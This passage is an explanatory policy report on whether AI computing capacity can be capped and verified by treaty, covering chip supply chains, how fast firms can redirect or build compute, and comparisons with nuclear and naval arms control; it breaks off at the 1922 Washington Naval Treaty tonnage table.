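# Limiting and Verifying AI Computing Capacity That Industry Can Scale Quickly

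## What is AI computing capacity, and why limit it?

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the computing power that companies and governments use to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from large data centers that hold thousands of specialised chips. How capable an AI system can become depends heavily on how much compute went into it, so some researchers have proposed limiting compute by law or treaty, much as earlier treaties limited missiles and warships. But AI chips are commercial goods. Businesses use the same chips to answer customers' questions, write software and train the next model, and they keep buying more.

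### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images. A GPU can run far more calculations in parallel than a computer's ordinary processor, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US government commission on China wrote for Congress. Nvidia, an American company, designs the GPUs that dominate the market. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium.

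Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so most figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them from earnings reports and analysts' work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had together shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. The H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022, cost about $34,000 at release.

One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link many into a cluster, a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Clusters sit in data centers, groups of buildings with the power and cooling to keep many computers running. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts,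 about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant past the chips and put large chillers outdoors.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that most frontier developers, those that build the most capable models of the day, use chips that belong to someone else. A limit on "a company's compute" would therefore have to specify whether it covers the chips a company owns or the chips it uses.

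Those chips do two kinds of work. Training produces or changes a model by processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the numerical values, called weights, that determine the model's behavior. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. A training run for a leading model can occupy a large cluster for weeks. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less hardware, but a company with millions of users runs many copies.

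### Units

Computer scientists measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOP is the total number of operations performed, and FLOP/s is the number hardware performs per second. xAI's model Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro, whose AI processor performs about 3.8 × 10¹³ operations per second, would need some 400,000 years to do the same work.

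Different chips run at very different rates, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. (An 8-bit operation handles numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common in AI.) Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion such operations per second for the H100, but the chip reaches that rate only by skipping zeros in the data. Without skipping zeros, its peak rate is about 1,979 trillion.

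Google's old TPU v3 makes a convenient worked example. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, give its rate as 123 trillion operations per second:

123 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 0.062 H100-equivalents

It takes about sixteen TPU v3s to match one H100, while Google's much newer TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. A million TPU v3s therefore amount to 62,000 H100-equivalents, and a million TPUv7s to 2.3 million. A treaty that counted only chips would not capture this 37-fold difference.

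A limit on FLOP/s delays a given training run but doesn't rule it out. Grok 4's developer used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which at peak speed perform roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. Real runs take longer because chips seldom hold their peak speed. With half the chips, the same run would take about twice as long.

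H100-equivalents are a rough measure because they are based on specifications on paper and leave out memory and the speed of communication between chips, which both matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026 listing) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. A limit written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that increase. Still, H100-equivalents are the most widely used unit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

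### The supply chain

Making an advanced AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Each EUV machine weighs about 165 tons. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light and a different optical design, and USCC points out that their owners cannot upgrade them to EUV.

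Nvidia and most other chip designers have no factories. They spend a year or longer on a design, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, then send the files to a manufacturer, which fabricates the chips by building up circuits on silicon discs called wafers. TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

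The processor then needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory achieves this speed by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, this memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and the shortage as likely to last through 2027.

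Packaging connects the processor to its memory. TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than conventional packaging. Limited capacity for this step held back the whole industry in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded it.

More companies take part in the steps after packaging. Nvidia, independent server makers and the big cloud companies all assemble chips into servers and racks. Many firms build data centers, but the projects are very large. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, involves about $32 billion in construction and equipment, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of work.

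The last input is electricity. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center needs roughly twice the power its chips draw, so 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's, so few countries could host capacity on that scale.

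The supply chain is therefore most concentrated at the top, with one supplier of EUV machines, one dominant chip manufacturer and three makers of memory. China is the main exception. After US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company turned to a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. Checks at TSMC would not cover these chips.

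### Why compute looked governable

The standard account of governing AI through its hardware is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers from universities, non-profits and OpenAI. They credit T. Hwang with an early version of the idea from 2018. They compare compute with the other inputs to an AI model, and with the finished model, on four properties.

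| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but they give concrete reasons for them. Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw as much power as a town. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Sastry and colleagues concede that some sites could escape notice, and that inspectors who find a data center still can't tell from that alone which models its chips are running.

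Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone else must get their own chip or rent one, and the holder can cut off a renter. While one customer occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same computing power. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

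Quantifiability is the simplest of the four properties. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, but nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. The concentrated supply chain makes the other properties easier to exploit, because a government can act on a handful of firms. The paper warns that the supply chain could become less concentrated, and that substitutes for EUV might yield high-end chips at a considerable loss of efficiency.

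Governments regulate most products through rules on their use, but for AI these would need support from rules on development. Sastry and colleagues argue that copies of a finished model can run on little hardware and can leak or be stolen, after which regulators have little hope of finding them all. A single use can also do damage far beyond its setting, for instance if a model helps to design a pathogen and the design spreads. Compute is the input to development that governments can most easily regulate.

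The paper sets out twelve possible mechanisms, including reporting rules, an international chip registry, subsidies for beneficial projects and measures to change the overall pace of AI progress, but it does not call for a ceiling. Its authors disagreed about which mechanisms, if any, were desirable. In a shorter summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory study, and that it is healthy to suspect bias in a paper with several co-authors at OpenAI. The four properties give governments reason to think they can control the hardware, but whether they could limit its quantity is a harder question.

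### For and against limits

People who favor limits mostly want to slow the most capable systems, or to make their development conditional on safety. If the strongest models need the most compute, limiting compute would delay them and allow more time for testing. In July 2026, according to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted the means to slow down later, not a cap on chips now. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives a general reason to act early. Regulators normally impose penalties after something has gone wrong, and that approach fails when the harm is too large for anyone to compensate for.

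The same article acknowledges the weaknesses of limiting compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A dangerous specialised model of that size would fall below any limit aimed at giant systems, and a limit strict enough to catch it would also catch harmless work. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Heim and colleagues reply that the best models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, so long as more compute keeps producing better models. This supports using limits to slow the most advanced models, but it does little to address the concern that a fixed level of danger takes less compute to reach each year.

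Opponents argue that a ceiling on chips would sacrifice benefits, since it would restrict medical research and office software as much as hazardous uses. They also worry about concentrated power, because whoever allocates a capped supply of compute decides who may build advanced AI. Heim and colleagues themselves warn of regulatory capture, lost civil liberties and entrenched authoritarian regimes.

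The third objection concerns national advantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while China's leaders ignored it, and that China, being behind, gains whenever the leader slows down. They also argue that AI is unsuited to arms control because it is an industrial capability, and computing time, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting hardware would see no difference.

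This contradicts Sastry and colleagues on computing time, though each side is right about something different. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, but the count does not show what the chips are doing. The prediction that China would cheat rests on its record in trade agreements and on Soviet conduct during the Cold War. That is a strong reason to refuse a limit that nobody can check, but a much weaker reason to refuse one under which cheating would be discovered in time. The case for a limit therefore depends largely on whether it can hold for a commercial product whose new supply, by Epoch AI's estimate, doubles every nine months.

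## How fast can industry expand, redirect or withdraw capacity?

The nine-month doubling describes how quickly companies buy new chips. A company that needs more compute for one job can get it faster by reassigning chips it already controls or renting someone else's. Building a data center takes much longer, and building a chip factory takes longer still.

| Change | Typical time | Main obstacle |
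|---|---|---|
| Switching chips from inference to training | Hours to days | Lost revenue; network links between chips |
| Renting chips | Days to weeks | Shortage of free chips |
| Building a data center | One to four years | Power and permits |
| Building a chip or memory factory | Years | Construction and specialised equipment |

Companies rarely publish how long they take to switch or rent chips, so estimates of those times are rough. Satellite images and permits give better evidence of how long construction takes.

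### Switching chips from inference to training

Inference and training can run on the same chips, so an operator can switch chips from inference to training without installing new hardware. To do this, the operator stops sending users' requests to a group of chips and loads training software onto them.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of what Grok 4 took. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format developers often use for training. (Its 8-bit rate, which defines the H100-equivalent, is twice as high.) Chips spend part of any run waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of their peak rate. For 100,000 H100s, that gives:

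100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

One million H100s would finish the same run in about three days.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. If OpenAI had moved the inference half to a single training run, it could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three to four days. A company that started building a 100,000-chip data center for the same purpose would probably wait more than a year before the run could begin. Redirecting existing chips can matter more than building new ones, and a limit that covered only new construction would not prevent it.

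The largest training runs now need more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take about nine months to perform that much computation, and a million would take four weeks.

Three days is an optimistic figure for a real company. Training needs fast links between chips, and a large developer's chips are spread across many sites. Operators have joined several campuses into one training cluster, but Epoch AI says this is uncommon and has happened only below the largest scale. Developers also do not control some of the chips that run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute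 in 2025. Anthropic may be unable to reassign those chips to research.

A developer that takes chips away from inference also loses income. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so the developer has to turn paying customers away. This loss deters a business more than it deters a government that has decided to break an agreement. Developers can also find chips for a large training run without reducing inference. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs, so a developer could free a great deal of compute by postponing experiments, without losing customers.

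Chips can go back to inference just as easily once a run ends. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. A developer that has just trained a new model can therefore run it on a very large scale without buying more hardware.

### Renting chips

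OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, even though the company rents almost all of its chips. A developer can also rent out a whole site to a competitor. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, opened its Colossus 1 data center in 2024, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user.

Renting makes a large training run affordable to many more organisations. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. At $2 an hour, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $140 million. Buying the same chips at the H100's release price would cost $3.4 billion, not including buildings and power.

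A customer can rent AI chips within days or weeks only if a cloud company has some free, and large blocks are hard to find. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term contracts. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the 20.2 million that chip companies had sold by then. Other businesses already use most of the remaining chips, so a new customer would often have to outbid them or wait for a contract to end.

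Renting chips does not change the world's total computing capacity, so it would not undermine a worldwide ceiling. But a company or country could use rented chips to exceed its own ceiling within weeks if the rule counted only chips the company owned or chips located in the country.

### Building data centers

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that companies take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI measures from the start of construction, so these figures exclude the time companies spend finding land, obtaining permits and arranging a power supply.

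Operators start using a site before all of it is built. They open one building at a time, so capacity rises in large steps. The three largest operating sites by compute all grew this way, according to Epoch AI's estimates and its late November 2026 figures.

| Site and owner | Last estimate of zero capacity | Early capacity (H100-equivalents) | Spring 2026 | Late November 2026 | Power for computing equipment |
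|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | September 2025 | 280,000 (October 2025) | 560,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | June 2025 | 130,000 (September 2025) | 510,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | May 2025 | 300,000 (June 2025) | 690,000 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |

Construction at all three sites began before the date of zero capacity. Epoch AI expects its dates for leading sites to be off by up to three months in either direction, and its capacity figures by a factor of about 1.3. Even so, Colossus 2 gained more than 800,000 H100-equivalents in about thirteen months. By comparison, Colossus 1 had about 100,000 when it became the world's largest AI data center in September 2024.

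New Carlisle draws the most power but ranks third in compute, because it runs Amazon's Trainium chips, which perform less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest. Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nineteen hours if the whole site were used for one run. Epoch AI warns that companies are more likely to delay such projects than to speed them up.

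Power is the main bottleneck at this stage. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that electricity production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centers. Some developers shorten the wait by generating their own electricity. According to Epoch AI, the plan for Abilene was to start on natural gas burned at the site and connect to the grid later, when it needed more power. A government usually has some authority over grid connections, power plants and building permits, so it could slow a project long before any chips arrived, whether the project uses the grid or its own power. This would not affect sites already in operation.

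### Building chip factories

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in compute will slow because AI developers have to get it in increasingly slow ways. They once needed to rent only a small amount. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of GPUs, with long negotiations and delivery times. Further growth requires new data centers and more factory capacity, which takes even longer.

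Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The part of the chip that does the calculating has not been in short supply. The packaging shortage has since eased, but memory remains scarce. Li and Bye used projected memory shipments to estimate how many GPUs the industry could make through 2027. The length of the memory shortage suggests that even very strong demand cannot get new plants running quickly.

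Output can still jump without a new factory. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The compute in those shipments rose even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix shifted toward more powerful chips. A factory takes longer than three months to build, so the increase must have come from existing plants, and a treaty that limited the number of factories would not have covered it.

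Factories therefore limit how fast the world's computing capacity can grow, but they limit any single buyer much less. A determined government or company can expand its own capacity faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply.

### Growth during an 18-month negotiation

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months, measures growth in the total stock of compute since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

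Suppose governments take 18 months to negotiate a ceiling. If quarterly sales double every nine months, they would quadruple during the talks. If growth has been steady for some time, the total stock would also quadruple, from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 80 million by the middle of 2027. A ceiling set at the stock on the first day of talks would then require the parties to give up three-quarters of their chips, and a ceiling at twice that level would require them to give up half.

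Negotiators could base the ceiling on the stock they expect on the day of signing, but small errors in the growth rate produce large errors in the forecast. The stock would reach about 57 million by then if it doubled every year, but almost 300 million if it grew sixfold every year. A ceiling of 80 million would have no effect in the slower case and would require drastic cuts in the faster one. Talks about a ceiling would also give companies a reason to order early. An interim freeze on purchases would address both problems, but governments would need a way to verify the freeze before they had agreed on how to verify the ceiling.

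Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. At the current growth rate, roughly a fifth of all the compute ever sold would be in transit or awaiting installation at any given time. A treaty would need to specify whether to count chips from the date of sale or the date they go into service.

These figures also understate the growth in capacity to run AI agents. At the pace reported in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), that capacity would grow nearly tenfold during an 18-month negotiation, while H100-equivalents would grow about fourfold. However, that pace is based on a single year and may not continue.

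Heavy spending on compute makes it harder to agree on cuts, because a company and its lenders will resist a rule that makes the company switch off chips it has just paid for. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, spending on AI data centers and their equipment was 1.4% of US GDP, up from 0.7% before the boom.

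The same spending could also make growth more fragile. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money, so a loss of investor confidence could slow purchases sooner than a treaty would. There is little sign of that so far. An Epoch AI case study of Anthropic from August 2026 concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

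### How to make a reduction last

Companies can cut capacity even faster than they add it. An operator can switch chips off in minutes, or rent them out, sell them or ship them to another site. Most of these steps are easy to undo. The operator can restart idle chips within hours and gets rented chips back when the contract ends. A company that sold its chips can buy replacements if any are for sale.

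Small reductions can be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 fall from about 280,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then return to 280,000 in early November. SpaceXAI may have removed chips and installed others, but a change of that size is within the margin of error Epoch AI gives for most sites. Power use is also an uncertain guide, because idle time and maintenance typically keep a data center's average draw at 60–80% of its capacity.

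If every chip factory stopped tomorrow, the world would keep most of its current AI computing capacity for some years. AI hardware generally lasts several years, and most of it is new. With 2.5-fold growth a year, about 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old. Epoch AI judges that retirements have had little effect on the total.

How long a reduction lasts depends on the slowest step needed to reverse it. Idle chips only need to be turned back on. If a government also had the power equipment removed from a site, the operator would have to reinstall it, which could take many months. If the chips were destroyed, their owner would have to obtain new ones. But when the total stock of compute doubles every nine months, companies buy as much in that time as they had bought in all the years before. Even a country that destroyed every chip it held could therefore rebuild its stock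 fairly soon if it could keep buying.

A lasting cut would therefore need to both remove existing chips and limit new supply. Memory and packaging are the most promising places to limit supply, because few companies do this work and they need years to build new plants. Inspectors would also have to watch the existing chips being destroyed, or count them into storage that the owner could not open unnoticed. A government could get stored chips back if the agreement collapsed, which might make storage easier to accept. But storage gives less protection, because the owner could seize the chips and put them back to work within weeks.

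A treaty that limits only hardware would also have to leave countries with few chips. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. To keep a country a year away from completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, a treaty could let it keep only about 8,000 H100s, on the assumptions of the worked example, which is less than 1% of the capacity at Colossus 2. A country allowed to keep a million H100s could finish the run in three days, perhaps before inspectors noticed that it had started.

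## How does such capacity differ from a fixed arsenal?

Cold War arms control dealt mostly with weapons that governments owned, kept for decades and hoped never to use. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). While such a treaty was working, a count of the other side's missile silos stayed accurate for months, whereas a count of the world's AI chips goes out of date within weeks. Companies own most of those chips and earn money from them.

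### Silos, warheads and chips

| | Missile silos and warheads | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the stock | Slow | Doubles about every nine months |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Almost none | The main reason the capacity exists |
| Time to replace | Years | Weeks by renting, one to four years by building |
| Visibility | Satellites can see silos but not warheads | Satellites can see large data centers but not chips or their work |
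| Is the counted item the danger? | Yes | No, the danger comes from models and their use |

A ceiling is easy to check if the stock hardly changes, because inspectors can count once and then look for exceptions. With compute, they would also have to track deliveries. If a country's capacity doubled every nine months, a six-month-old count would miss more than a third of the current total.

Ownership matters because a government that signs a missile treaty only has to control its own armed forces, whereas to limit compute it would have to pass laws that bind private companies and enforce them against firms with strong reasons to keep expanding. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. But commerce also leaves evidence. Epoch AI can estimate chip sales from earnings reports, which nobody could do for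 a nuclear arsenal.

Dismantling a stored warhead saves its owner the cost of keeping it, whereas switching off a chip loses a company income. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states gave up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers kept far more destructive bombs because of their political value. Compute is valuable to both armed forces and businesses, so by this standard the prospects for deep cuts are poor.

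Arsenals and computing capacity differ less in visibility than they seem to, because warheads and chips are both small objects inside large, conspicuous structures. Cold War negotiators often worked around this by limiting objects that satellites could see. Lamberth and Scharre point out that several treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because observers could not easily check what a missile carried. When a closer check was necessary, inspectors could often use physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. With chips, an inspector can see that one is running but has no simple instrument to tell whether it is training a prohibited model or answering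 customers' questions.

The most important difference is that a warhead is itself dangerous, so destroying it removes a danger, whereas chips are only a proxy for the real concern. Destroying chips removes the means of making or running something dangerous, but any model the state has already trained survives on a few storage drives.

This also makes counting errors less serious. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A single hidden warhead would be a grave violation, but a thousand hidden H100s would need about eight years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, under the assumptions of the earlier worked example. Inspectors could therefore miss many small caches and still catch the violations that matter. The article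 concedes, however, that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give AI the same all-or-nothing value as the bomb.

### Distinguishability and integration

States have managed to limit some technologies that have both civilian and military uses, but not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain much of the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell prohibited uses from permitted ones. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. They argue that states must monitor more closely when distinguishability is low, but that high integration makes close monitoring riskier because inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

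*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the two extremes with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets.

In the early 1960s, long-range missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for both. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads, while the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos. American analysts could now use satellite images to tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections,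 and the two sides agreed on the first limits on long-range missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and found a pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreed limits, with several ways to check them | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles: agreed limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreed limits, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreed limits |

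They call the last combination a dead zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the American Space Shuttle be counted as a weapon.

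Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, but their evidence does not directly cover limits on compute. Their prediction concerns the algorithms inside military systems, and they excluded components such as microprocessors, though they say most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and widely used. The pattern also rests on few cases, with only two technologies in the easiest category and five in the hardest. Political events such as the end of détente influenced some of the outcomes.

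Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian uses are by four features: its physical appearance, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from civilian to military use. By most of these measures, the uses of compute are hard to tell apart. A data center looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing, and developers use the same chips for ordinary and dangerous models. Deployment is more revealing, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, but companies also run inference on such clusters. Conversion takes hours to days. Compute is also highly integrated across civilian and military life, and increasingly so, as businesses, laboratories and armed forces all use AI.

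Daley places compute between the silo and the fermenter, because a large cluster is a physical installation that draws a great deal of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. Where compute falls between the two depends on what a treaty prohibits. If the treaty allows some kinds of training and forbids others, compute resembles the fermenter. If the treaty instead limits capacity, by capping the chips or FLOP/s that a country may hold, every AI chip counts regardless of its use, so inspectors only have to distinguish AI chips from ordinary ones. Compute is then more like a warship, which is widely useful but hard to mistake for anything else. However, a capacity limit also restricts harmless uses, which make up most of the demand.

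States can also make a technology easier to distinguish. The superpowers did this with missiles, though mainly for military and engineering reasons. For example, governments could require companies to keep large training clusters at separate sites, but companies could then no longer move chips freely between jobs.

### Is "count-and-cap" a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison with arsenals altogether. In July 2026 they accused both the American and Chinese governments of a "category error" for treating AI as a class of weapons suited to the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. In their view, states compete over the inputs to AI, such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy, and arms control never had the machinery for such a competition. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of their article from ideas that arose in conversation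 with one of them.)

Inspectors can count the chips, chip factories and power plants that AI computing capacity depends on. Lamberth and Scharre call chips "a controllable physical resource" and argue that even imperfect controls could work, because a prohibited actor needs so many chips. Klyman and Piliero are skeptical of the nuclear analogy but agree that governments can control compute.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want the United States and its allies to apply strict export controls to hardware, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". No government can do that without a good idea of where the chips are. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that a country can refuse to sell chips without its rival's consent, whereas a treaty needs the rival's cooperation. The difference is real, since a supplier's sales records don't cover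 chips that the rival makes itself. But it concerns access and trust, and has little to do with whether AI belongs to the wrong category.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of weak enforcement also applies to the export controls they recommend. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If these cases show that chips are too hard to track for a treaty, they also count against those controls.

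A warhead remains about as destructive after ten years, but a chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a fixed set of chips could after three years do work that once required sixteen times as many. Image recognition may not be typical, but any similar trend would make a fixed limit on computing capacity less restrictive over time, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

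AI Frontiers makes a narrower case against the nuclear analogy. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI has no input as easy to withhold. Compute comes closest, but Chinese companies could eventually reproduce the supply chain. The article argues for standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization over an inspectorate for AI. Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest rules on what states do with AI instead of limits on what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

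The historical part of the charge is easier to test, because states have negotiated limits on industrial capacity before. Dodge and Hochberg cite one discouraging case, Atoms for Peace, a 1953 American plan to share civilian nuclear technology that sometimes helped countries build weapons. Three other agreements to restrain or inspect an industry had very different results.

### The Washington Naval Treaty (1922)

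After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each building large fleets of battleships at great expense. In Washington in February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty text, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these ceilings in tons:

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
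| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

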